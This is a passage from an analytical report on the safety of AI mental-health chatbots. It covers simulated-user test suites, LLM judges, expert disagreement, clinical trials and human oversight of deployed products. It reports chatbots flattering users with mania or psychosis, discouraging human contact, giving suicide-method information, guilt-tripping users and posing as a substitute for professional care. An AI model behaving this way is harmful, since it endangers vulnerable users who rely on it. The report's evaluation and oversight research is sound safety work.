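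However, finding something comforting does not prove that it is beneficial. In the same survey, young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it about as helpful as others found spending time with people in person, yet those with strong in-person friendships tended to be lonely less often. The dispute is over whether a companion helps isolated people connect with others or makes it easier to go without them. Gallup's data can't show which, and the OpenAI and MIT trial was not designed to. Researchers could test this better by recruiting isolated people, offering some a companion and others a different kind of support, and following both groups for many months.

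Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence supports limiting particular features more than banning companions for everyone. A company could remove guilt-tripping, pleading and claims of need from the companion's messages for all users, and switch off romantic role-play for minors, while leaving adults free to keep a companion they value. Before withdrawing a companion, the company should give users notice and help them find other support.

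## Testing conversations for safety before release

A company that forbids its companion chatbot to plead with users still has to check that the chatbot follows the rule. Testers can stage conversations before release and score the replies, so that they find failures before users do. Clinical trials are still needed to find out whether patients get better, because these tests only examine the chatbot's behaviour.

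### How a test works

Testers begin by writing scenarios, usually with clinicians. One might describe a man of 45 who has lost his job, drinks heavily and mentions suicide only if someone asks. A test made up of explicit statements would make most chatbots look safer than they are, because chatbots cope better with plain statements than with hints. When the company Mpathic ran six major models through role-plays designed by 50 clinicians, the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

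Next, someone has to play the user. A script makes comparison fair because every chatbot gets the same messages, but a scripted user can't answer a question the writer didn't expect. In most recent tests, an LLM plays the user and can respond freely, though it may not sound like someone in distress. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *VERA-MH*, on a test suite that the American company Spring Health helped develop. Their early simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told the LLM to match each character's way of speaking and to leave when the conversation stopped being useful. After that, many simulated users left in apparent frustration.

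The length of the conversation can change the result too. Suppose 97% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable. On a test of single replies it looks nearly perfect, but if its failures occur independently, 46% of its conversations will contain at least one bad reply by the twentieth turn. (A turn is one message from the user and the chatbot's answer.)

Scoring guides convert the transcript into a result. Some count harmful replies, while others check for good practice, such as asking whether the person has a plan. An average over many items can hide one disastrous sentence, and counting only failures doesn't measure whether the chatbot helped.

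Testers usually use a second LLM when they have thousands of conversations to score. They usually access the chatbot through an API, the connection software developers use, which bypasses the consumer app's memory, filters and pop-up crisis messages. The app may therefore be safer or more dangerous than the version tested.

### The 2025 studies

Some of the best-known early findings came from researchers who judged chatbots by the standards of human therapists. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues concluded that stigma and inappropriate responses prevent LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers. That October a team at Brown University presented a list of 15 ethical risks drawn up with practitioners. The team matched the behaviour of LLM "counselors" to specific violations of professional standards, such as giving users a false sense of empathy (Brown University, *New study*, 2025).

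Both studies are still useful as lists of what to test, but companies have since released several generations of models. The 2026 tests show large improvements in the best general-purpose chatbots and much smaller ones in some other products.

### An audit of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues), published in *Nature Medicine* on 7 August 2026, is the most detailed study of how replies go wrong over several turns. It introduces SIM-VAIL, a system in which one LLM plays a vulnerable user and tries to draw a chatbot into an unsafe reply.

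Three psychiatrists on the team wrote 30 user profiles. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, winning approval for a risky plan or relying on the chatbot emotionally. An LLM playing the user talked to each of nine chatbot models three times per profile, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user marked the chatbot as having failed. Another LLM scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including an overall score for "concerning behavior".

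Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, where 1 is the best. GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning replies, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the fewest. When the team replaced the vulnerable users with a psychologically healthy adult who had the same six aims, the scores were significantly lower.

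That last comparison supports the paper's main idea that ordinary supportiveness can worsen a particular illness. Enthusiasm about a business plan is harmless for most people, but it could encourage someone with mania who has barely slept for a week and wants to invest everything they own. Scores also rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis.

The team then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of several hundred conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in the original version throughout the five turns that the team followed, but only by about 0.4 of a point on the ten-point scale, so one good reply did not fix a conversation that was already going badly.

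Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", but the simulated user had instructions to provoke failures. The scores are good evidence of which models fail under pressure and with which users, although they can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the same behaviour.

The evidence for the automated judge is also weaker than the word "validated" suggests. The team asked 27 doctors to rate a sample of single exchanges. The correlation was 0.49 between a doctor's ratings and the judge's, and 0.41 between two doctors' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The judge thus agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but the doctors did not agree closely. Only ten of them gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. Agreement was better when the paper's first author, a psychiatrist who had helped design the test, rated 270 whole conversations.

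Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings, and one of the lead authors works there. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine models. By the time the paper came out, most of those models had successors.

### Three current test suites

VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. It uses 100 simulated users in proportions set by clinicians, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and ten at no risk. Each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. An LLM judge then answers up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. The chatbot's handling of each of these five areas is rated as best practice, suboptimal or potentially very harmful.

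The questions on each subject go from the most serious failure to the least, and the judge moves to the next subject as soon as it finds a failure. The developer therefore learns the most serious failure found on each subject, but not whether there were lesser ones. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220, so cost is a poor reason to release a chatbot untested.

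They ran VERA-MH on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and reported a grid of 20 figures for each model because a single score can mislead. Spring Health, however, advertises a single score for its own AI, 82 out of 100, and says it beats general-purpose chatbots. The company had revised its product's protocols after an earlier result, and the score rose. The increase may reflect a real improvement in safety. But Spring Health helped write the test, and the simulated users' profiles are public, so a good score could partly reflect preparation for these particular users.

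*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) keeps its test conversations secret for this reason. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each on the same 200 simulated patients. The conversations lasted up to 20 turns and covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, sometimes together. Forty of the patients had none of these risks.

GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 98.96 out of 100. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined-risk score, 96.11. This score covers only how well a model recognises and explores danger, and the weakest configuration scored 52.39. Nearly every model recognised the risk and sounded supportive, but they differed in whether they then asked what a clinician would need to know, such as how immediate the danger was and what might protect the person. Scores on these questions ranged from 22.1 to 93.1.

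K-Bench also shows that a company building a mental health product by giving a general model a new prompt can't assume the product is as safe as the original model. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether the prompt described a warm source of emotional support or just "a helpful assistant". The supportive prompt improved the combined-risk score in 24 pairs and worsened it in 37, though it helped a few weak models a great deal, including one that gained almost 18 points. Giving models more time to reason did not help on average either.

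Keeping the cases secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are fair. Vowels and colleagues compared the simulated patients' language with that of real chatbot users and found substantial overlap. But the real conversations came from studies that excluded people at risk, so the comparison isn't evidence that the simulated suicidal patients were realistic.

MIRROR-Eval, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, tests products in the form the public uses. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes 960 conversations of 20 turns each between simulated users and six products, held between May and July 2026. All the simulated users had thoughts of suicide, and half also had a plan. An LLM judge flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as discouraging human contact or giving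 information about suicide methods.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |

The character presented as a therapist did worst. When the user had a plan, GPT-5.5 became safer, with its rate falling from 23.3% to 10.0%, but Grok became less safe, with its rate rising from 65% to 100%. Grok responded badly despite recognising the crisis in 85% of its conversations. In the companion apps, replies that could cause shame or stigma became less common once the user had a plan, but replies that presented the companion as a substitute for professional care nearly tripled.

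GPT-5.5 ranked first on K-Bench, yet 48.3% of its conversations in MIRROR-Eval received at least one flag for harm. Scoring explains much of the difference. K-Bench averages many items, most of which a good model gets right, whereas a single lapse in 20 replies is enough for a flag in MIRROR-Eval. The two suites also used different patients, and only MIRROR-Eval tested the finished product.

Some of the flags may be wrong. Liao and colleagues asked six experts whether they agreed with the definitions of harmful behaviour, but did not report having clinicians check the judge's flags. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps, and the team revised its guide in response. Wrong flags could explain the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5, but not the wider gap between Claude and Character.AI.

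### When expert raters disagree

All these judges are meant to reproduce expert opinion, which assumes that experts agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. Three certified psychiatrists separately rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Llama 3.2, without knowing which model wrote them. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, likely harm and whether the reply made the limits of AI clear. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together.

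The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the choice of rater or chance. A value of 1 would mean the choice of rater made no difference, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for the limits of AI. Taking all eight qualities together, only about 27% of the variation reflected the replies themselves. Agreement among the doctors in the 810-conversation audit was about as poor, at 0.31.

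The scores for the limits of AI show most clearly how passing can depend on which psychiatrist rates a reply. Suppose a reply needs at least 3 out of 5 to pass. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, so at least 92% would fail. A colleague, whose scores ranged from 3 to 5, would have passed them all. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one nearly always gave a 2. Those scores average 3, so the reply would just pass, although neither psychiatrist gave it a 3.

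In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a reply earned a high score only if the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to provide therapy. The third psychiatrist said there is no objective test for a good response. Both the strict and lenient positions are reasonable, and further training might not reconcile them.

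Three raters, all trained in the United States, are too few to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that even well-prepared experts can disagree in this way. The raters disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but the difference was only about 0.14 of a point.

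Raters agree much more when they use the test suites. In VERA-MH's validation study, led by Kate Bentley of Spring Health, clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance. Narrow questions help, because two people can easily agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number. The raters also came from Spring Health, so they may have shared an outlook. Under VERA-MH's guide, raters mark a chatbot down if it fails to remind the user that it is an AI, which is the point that divided the psychiatrists. The lenient psychiatrist could apply this rule correctly while still thinking it unnecessary. High agreement therefore shows that raters can follow a rule consistently, but it is weak evidence that the rule is right.

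In K-Bench, clinicians gave identical answers on 89.4% of items, and the automated judge matched their consensus on 94.2%. These figures need more caution because neither corrects for chance. Two raters who each answered "yes" to 95% of questions at random would still agree about 90% of the time. Matching a consensus is also easier than matching another individual, so the figures do not show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician.

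It would make more sense for a regulator to set strict limits on concrete failures, such as supplying a suicide method, and to decide openly on contested points, such as how often a chatbot must mention that it is an AI. A single pass mark on an average score would be hard to defend. Jafari and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the level of agreement for each quality, disclose whose clinical outlook the scores reflect, and have people review the most disputed cases.

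### A second model that reviews replies

A judge can also run inside the product. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) pairs a chatbot with a second LLM that checks each reply before the user sees it. This judge either allows the reply or returns it with comments for the chatbot to try again. In the audit's experiment with replaced replies, correcting one bad reply made the next few slightly better, which offers some support for this approach.

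The reviewer follows a guide for scoring motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. A good counsellor in this style reflects back what the person has said, asks permission before advising and avoids lecturing. To check the reviewer, the team had it score 259 real counselling sessions that trained annotators had labelled as high or low quality. Its scores clearly separated the two groups and correlated with those of a clinician on the team, who rated 50 of the sessions.

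In simulated conversations, the reviewed chatbot sought the user's collaboration more often (by 0.81 standard deviations) and offered more reflections per question (by 0.94), both large gains by the usual conventions. Experts who evaluated the conversations also saw improvements, with some reservations. But Kim and colleagues scored the replies with the same guide that the reviewer had used to correct them, so the chatbot was bound to do well if it followed the comments. It was also a small, older model, GPT-4o-mini, and K-Bench's results for prompts suggest that stronger models may gain less from this kind of guidance.

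The gains also do not show that the system is safe in a crisis. Under the guide, replies score well for a collaborative style of counselling, and a reply can be warm, reflective and respectful without including a question about a suicide plan. MIRROR-Eval found that combination in the companion apps. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the apps listened without judgement 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots, but covered crisis referral in only 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for the chatbots. A reviewer meant for crises would need a guide to crisis care and its own test with suicidal users, including a count of the dangerous replies it allowed.

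### What longer simulations can add

Tests of single replies miss harm that builds up across replies, each of which may be acceptable on its own. One psychiatrist gave the example of a chatbot that reassures someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive at the time but delay treatment for years.

Longer simulations can show whether a chatbot's behaviour gets worse over a conversation. In the 810-conversation audit, simulated users who sought emotional reliance drew some of the most concerning replies, and those replies got worse sooner than they did for users with most other aims. Simulation let the researchers find this without any real person becoming dependent. They could also change one message and rerun the conversation, which would be impossible with a patient.

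Even so, current tests are short. The audit stopped at 10 turns, K-Bench and MIRROR-Eval at 20, and VERA-MH at 30. Some K-Bench conversations ended before the chatbot reached safety planning or a referral, and K-Bench does not score steps the chatbot did not reach. VERA-MH treats every conversation as the first, so it can't detect problems that depend on what the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations.

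Testers could simulate a month of evening conversations, with memory switched on and a user whose life changes between sessions. They could check whether the chatbot detected that the user had stopped mentioning friends, or whether it still suggested seeing a doctor after the user had refused several times. Adding turns to each conversation might achieve little, because when Liao and colleagues tried conversations of 10 to 30 turns, most had settled into a pattern by about the fifteenth.

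Simulated users cannot lose sleep or grow lonelier, so simulations cannot measure the harm itself. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to study real people after they talk to a chatbot, measuring how certain they are of a belief, how open they are to evidence against it, how strongly they want to keep chatting, and how they sleep afterwards. People could also donate their transcripts and allow researchers to link the transcripts to health records. With enough data, researchers could check whether chatbots that score well on tests do less harm to their users.

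## Clinical evidence, and whom it covers

Several frameworks call for evidence that a chatbot helps real people. READI requires a chatbot to reduce symptoms and impairment, and WHO wants regulators to demand randomised trials. Such trials are still scarce for LLM chatbots. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviewed 27 studies published between 2023 and 2025, of which only three were randomised trials.

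### The Therabot trial

The best known of the three tested Therabot, Dartmouth College's purpose-built chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that the team recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Screening placed each person in one of three groups: major depression, generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

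Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. These percentages measure change from users' starting scores. Some users would probably have improved without the chatbot, so its effect is smaller than the percentages suggest.

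People used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a therapist. Nearly three-quarters were receiving no medication or other therapy at the time.

Staff monitored the conversations throughout and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected the chatbot 13 times after inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four people who had access, and at the same rate, a product with 100,000 similar users would need more than 26,000 over the same period. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a team of clinicians and researchers, and its results can't show what would happen without that team. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work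 fully autonomously in mental health.

Therabot's developers ran the trial themselves. Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson have since founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use, and by July 2026 further trials were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). The published results also come from one version of the software. Shankar and colleagues list its underlying model as Llama 2, which is now several generations old. A newer model might do better, but it would need testing.

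### What an effect size means

Researchers often report a trial's result as an effect size so they can compare studies that used different questionnaires. A common one, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. For depression in the Therabot trial, *d* was 0.845. If results in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average person with Therabot did better than about 80% of the people on the waiting list. The groups still overlap a good deal, so a randomly chosen Therabot user would do better than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 72% of the time.

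An effect of 0.845 is large by the usual conventions, but pooled results are much smaller. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The combined effect on depression was 0.21, which would put the average treated person ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. A stricter statistical method widened the margin of error to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk.

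Other meta-analyses give reasons for caution. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* likewise reports, across ten trials, a small benefit for depression and no significant benefit for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* rates the evidence of benefit as very low certainty, partly because trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

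The other two trials in the review by Shankar and colleagues were Chinese. Zhao's trial of 865 people found significant reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety after four weeks. Ye's trial of a chatbot called WarmGPT had only 40 participants and reported effects of 0.42 for depression and 0.86 for anxiety. These figures use *r*, a different scale with a maximum of 1, so 0.86 would be an extraordinary result. Because the trial was so small, that result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

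### What the comparison group changes

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make it look more effective than it is. People who get the chatbot also get daily attention and a reason to expect improvement, while those on the list know they have been left out and may put off looking for other help. Participants can't be kept from knowing which group they are in, and most trials measure the outcome by asking them how they feel. A comparison with a waiting list therefore can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of being offered something.

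In the largest trial of 2026, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to the chatbot Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested a purpose-built product, ChatMind, against ChatGPT and no treatment. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial of Wysa among patients waiting for talking therapy in London. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, describes a year-long American trial of a maternal health chatbot that was not designed as therapy.

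| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 995 students | Waiting list; group therapy | 12 weeks | 2 points better than the waiting list on a 27-point scale; no clear difference from group therapy |
| ChatMind | 147 adults | No treatment; ChatGPT | 3 weeks | Better than no treatment on one of two scales; no better than ChatGPT |
| Wysa | 76 patients | Control group | 12 weeks | Similar change in both groups |
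| Maternal health chatbot | 400 pregnant women and new parents | Monthly children's books | 12 months | No significant difference |

Kai's clearest advantage was in anxiety, where students improved by about two points more than either comparison group on a 21-point scale. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), appears to analyse the same trial but counts 977 students. In that paper, average depression scores fell by 0.92 points with Kai and rose by 0.99 on the waiting list. About half the difference in depression, and slightly more than half the difference in anxiety, came from the waiting students getting worse.

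The benefit may still be real. If the students were going through a stressful period, Kai may have protected them from it, which would fit with anxiety rising by nearly the same amount in the therapy group as on the waiting list. But this also means that group therapy had no measurable benefit for anxiety, so it is a weak standard to beat. The outcomes were self-reported, and about 35% of participants had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. HCPLive reports that Anat Shoshani, the lead author, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

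Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can also make its benefit harder to detect. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-guided therapies for social anxiety, people on the waiting list improved so much (*d* = 0.54) that neither therapy was significantly better than waiting at the end of treatment. One therapy was significantly better a month later.

The ChatMind trial matters because it included ChatGPT, the chatbot most people use, alongside a purpose-built one. Both chatbots reduced depression by a similar amount compared with no treatment (*d* = 0.47 and 0.44) on the main questionnaire, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. A larger share of participants completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%). Kuta and colleagues planned a trial that could detect only very large differences, so the result doesn't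 prove that the two products are equally good. Still, makers of purpose-built chatbots need to show that their products offer an advantage over ChatGPT. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with students, shows a similar pattern. Chatbots reduced depression compared with little or no treatment (effect size 0.41), but two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable advantage.

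Trials have not shown consistently whether heavier use is a good sign. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students spent about twice as long with the chatbot as the least lonely, and their anxiety fell by more. In the maternal trial, people who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety. Neither team assigned anyone to use a chatbot more, so anxious parents may have had more questions, and students who felt better may have been more willing to continue. The main outcomes of the Kai trial did not include dependence, so its results can't show whether lonely students became more attached to the software as their anxiety fell.

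### Why trials miss rare harms

A trial large enough to detect a benefit can be far too small to detect a rare harm. Suppose that none of 106 treated people had a serious event (a hypothetical, not the Therabot trial's result). By the rule of three, applied earlier to missed crises, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.8% (three divided by 106), or 28,000 people among a million users. At that rate, a group of 106 would have no serious events about one time in 20.

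To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, researchers would need to treat 30,000 people without a single event. In practice they would need more, because people who never use a chatbot also attempt suicide, so the researchers would have to show a difference between the groups. Kuta and colleagues had no reports of adverse events, but they assigned only 104 people to a chatbot, and 55 of those completed every session.

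Supervision makes it even harder to judge from a trial how safe a chatbot is for people using it alone. According to EurekAlert!, clinicians review Kai's risk alerts, and a human support team is on call around the clock. Such trials should have this protection, but when staff help a suicidal participant in time, the trial records no harm, even though the same conversation might have led to harm for someone alone at home.

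Most evidence about crises therefore comes from other kinds of study. Shankar and colleagues found that 21 of the 27 studies they reviewed (78%) reported inadequate crisis detection. This counts studies that raised the problem, whether they interviewed a few users or tested products with simulated ones, so it doesn't mean that chatbots miss 78% of crises. One study of 25 chatbot characters built on ChatGPT found that 88% shut down the conversation because a simulated user's suicide risk was rising, but then resumed it. Another scored five consumer products at only 39% on monitoring users for risk.

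These results describe products from 2025 or earlier, and the best general-purpose models have since improved considerably in simulated tests. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that findings about particular models go out of date faster than journals can publish them. They also report that chatbots integrated with clinical care, including Therabot, had better safety records. Those products had different software and closer supervision, so it is hard to tell which made them safer.

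### Who is missing from the studies

The 27 studies came from 12 countries. Eleven of the studies were American, and almost none came from poorer countries, where the shortage of care is greatest and the argument for chatbots might be strongest. The reviewers considered only publications in English, so they may have missed some work from elsewhere. None of the studies followed people for more than 12 weeks.

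Benefits can also vary among people who do take part. In a study of 15,531 users of an AI tool for questioning negative thoughts, men, adolescents and people from the Middle East and North Africa had worse outcomes than others. Shankar and colleagues describe this as algorithmic bias. The model may well have performed worse for these groups, but the technique itself might also suit them less. In that case, the remedy would be a different exercise rather than a better model.

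Trials often deliberately exclude people with severe illness. The Kai trial excluded students with a severe psychiatric disorder, and the ChatMind trial excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment. This protects people whom an untested product might harm. But simulated users with psychosis or mania received some of the worst replies in the 810-conversation audit, so these trials provide the least evidence about the people who may be at greatest risk. Recruiting and retaining patients can also be difficult. The Wysa team screened 2,161 people to enroll 76, then lost contact with 30 of them.

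Children and teenagers are also poorly covered. The Therabot, Kai and ChatMind trials enrolled only adults. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used artificial users and clinical experts to evaluate a chatbot meant for young people. That is a sensible first step before giving a new product to depressed teenagers, but it can't show whether they would feel better or keep using it.

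### Language, culture and the case of Syria

A chatbot that works in English may need more than translation to work in other languages. Idioms for distress differ between cultures and dialects, and someone may describe grief as a physical complaint. A model that handles only the formal language could miss the meaning, and even one that interprets it correctly could recommend help that brings shame on the person's family.

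Shahin and Masry (2026), in *A conceptual multi-agent architecture for mental health triage*, consider Arabic speakers living in the aftermath of war, using Syria as their example. Northwest Syria has nearly four million people and two practising psychiatrists. Shahin and Masry argue that AI triage, a first assessment of how urgently someone needs help, can be safe there only if it understands the local dialect, fits local ways of expressing distress and seeking help, and leaves clinical responsibility with a human. Even a well-supervised system would fail if it misread the dialect, because its supervisors would receive the wrong cases.

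The proposed design would use separate AI components to screen the person, estimate severity, suggest a referral and follow up. Each component could decline to answer when uncertain. Community health workers trained under a WHO programme would review moderate cases, and a licensed clinician would review every severe or crisis case, and every case where the software declined to answer, before anyone acted. The design also has to account for surveillance, unreliable internet connections and shared phones.

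Shahin and Masry's proposal is entirely theoretical. They have built no prototype and have not yet consulted clinicians working in the region. They can't test the conversational parts because no collection of clinical conversations in Syrian Arabic exists, so the first step they propose is to build one.

Human review could also be a bottleneck. If 1% of the four million residents used the system in a year and it classed a fifth of them as severe or in crisis, clinicians would have 8,000 cases to review, or about 11 a day for each of the two psychiatrists. The design allows psychologists and trained general practitioners to share this work, but the shortage of clinicians that makes AI attractive also makes it harder to use safely.

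### Designing with the people who will use it

WHO's workshop recommended co-design with people who have lived experience. In practice, this means involving them while the app is being developed, not just asking a few users to comment once it is finished. People who have been suicidal might help decide what the chatbot should do at all, write test messages in words a clinician would not think of, and try out crisis replies before release. They also need enough authority to change the product, because a company that ships a reply despite their objections has only consulted them.

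*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* describes a pilot trial of Rosie, a Spanish-language chatbot designed with and for Latina mothers in the United States. The 30 participants were pregnant or had a baby younger than six months. Half received Rosie and the other half received monthly children's books. Participants had few symptoms at the start, so there was little room for the chatbot to improve their mental health.

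The trial can show whether mothers find Rosie acceptable, but not whether co-design made it safer, because the comparison group had no chatbot. Shankar and colleagues list co-design with clinicians as a helpful factor in 12 of their 27 studies. This too is a count of how often the subject came up, and it concerns clinicians, not patients. To test whether co-design improves safety, researchers could build two versions of a chatbot on the same model, one designed with people who have lived experience and one designed without them, and compare how often each gives a dangerous or alienating reply.

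Even without such a test, there is a good argument for co-design. One user whom Siddals and colleagues interviewed began avoiding subjects that triggered warnings. Developers could easily overlook this failure because the warnings were working as intended. But co-design participants have to resemble the eventual users. A panel of articulate adults who have recovered from depression may not notice what would put off a frightened teenager.

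### Ethics review of chatbot trials

Better evidence requires more trials, some of which must include people whom earlier trials left out. In September 2026 WHO published *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight*, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policymakers. It covers AI in all health research and is meant to help make that research responsible and beneficial to everyone.

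An ethics committee reviewing a chatbot trial faces some unusual problems. Therabot's users tended to write more at times such as the middle of the night, so the committee should ask who will be on duty then and how quickly they can respond. It also has to consider the comparison group, since a person on a waiting list can become suicidal without any software or staff detecting it. If the company updates its model during the trial, participants may no longer be using the product they agreed to test, and the results will combine data from two versions.

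Researchers also need to plan for the end of a trial. Three-quarters of the students who used Kai wanted to continue afterwards. Losing access on a fixed date could harm a lonely participant who has spent two hours a week with a chatbot, so researchers should explain at the start what will happen and arrange other support before they switch the chatbot off.

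## Human oversight, incident reporting and accountability after release

In the Therabot trial, staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. A company that releases a chatbot to thousands or millions of people has to decide how much of that supervision to keep. Most frameworks call for "human oversight", but the phrase could mean a clinician who approves each reply or an executive who can switch the product off.

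### Four kinds of oversight

| Arrangement | Cost as use grows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reads every exchange | Rises in step with use | Rare failures, because attention fades |
| A clinician reads exchanges that software flags | Rises with the number of alarms, many of them false | Whatever the software fails to flag |
| A clinician reads a random sample | The company can fix it in advance | Most rare failures |
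| A named person can suspend the product | Low | Problems that nobody brings to that person |

Clinicians can read every conversation if the product is small. If each conversation takes five minutes to read, 350,000 of them over ten months would require about 23 clinicians, each reading for 30 hours a week. If each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 had just one such conversation a week, reading them all would require nearly two million clinicians. Having clinicians approve replies before they are sent would also make users wait, perhaps overnight.

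Scult, Havlik and colleagues argue in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) that having people read every conversation could make a product less safe. They cite research in which motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As a chatbot improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and become more likely to miss the next one. The argument is plausible, but a distressed person's conversation may hold a reader's attention better than a monitoring task does, and the team did not compare this approach with an alternative.

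Sampling works well for common faults, such as agreeing too much with the user, but it easily misses rare ones, as with the 600 Ash conversations discussed earlier. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply, a random 1% sample of 350,000 conversations has a 30% chance of including any.

People responsible for suspending a product or reporting a user can do little if someone else can overrule them. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 are suing OpenAI for not reporting the shooter's ChatGPT account to the authorities after the company had flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that later suits allege public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to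 refer the account. OpenAI disputes this account. If the allegation is true, the reviewers recognized the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

### A report on 350,000 coaching conversations

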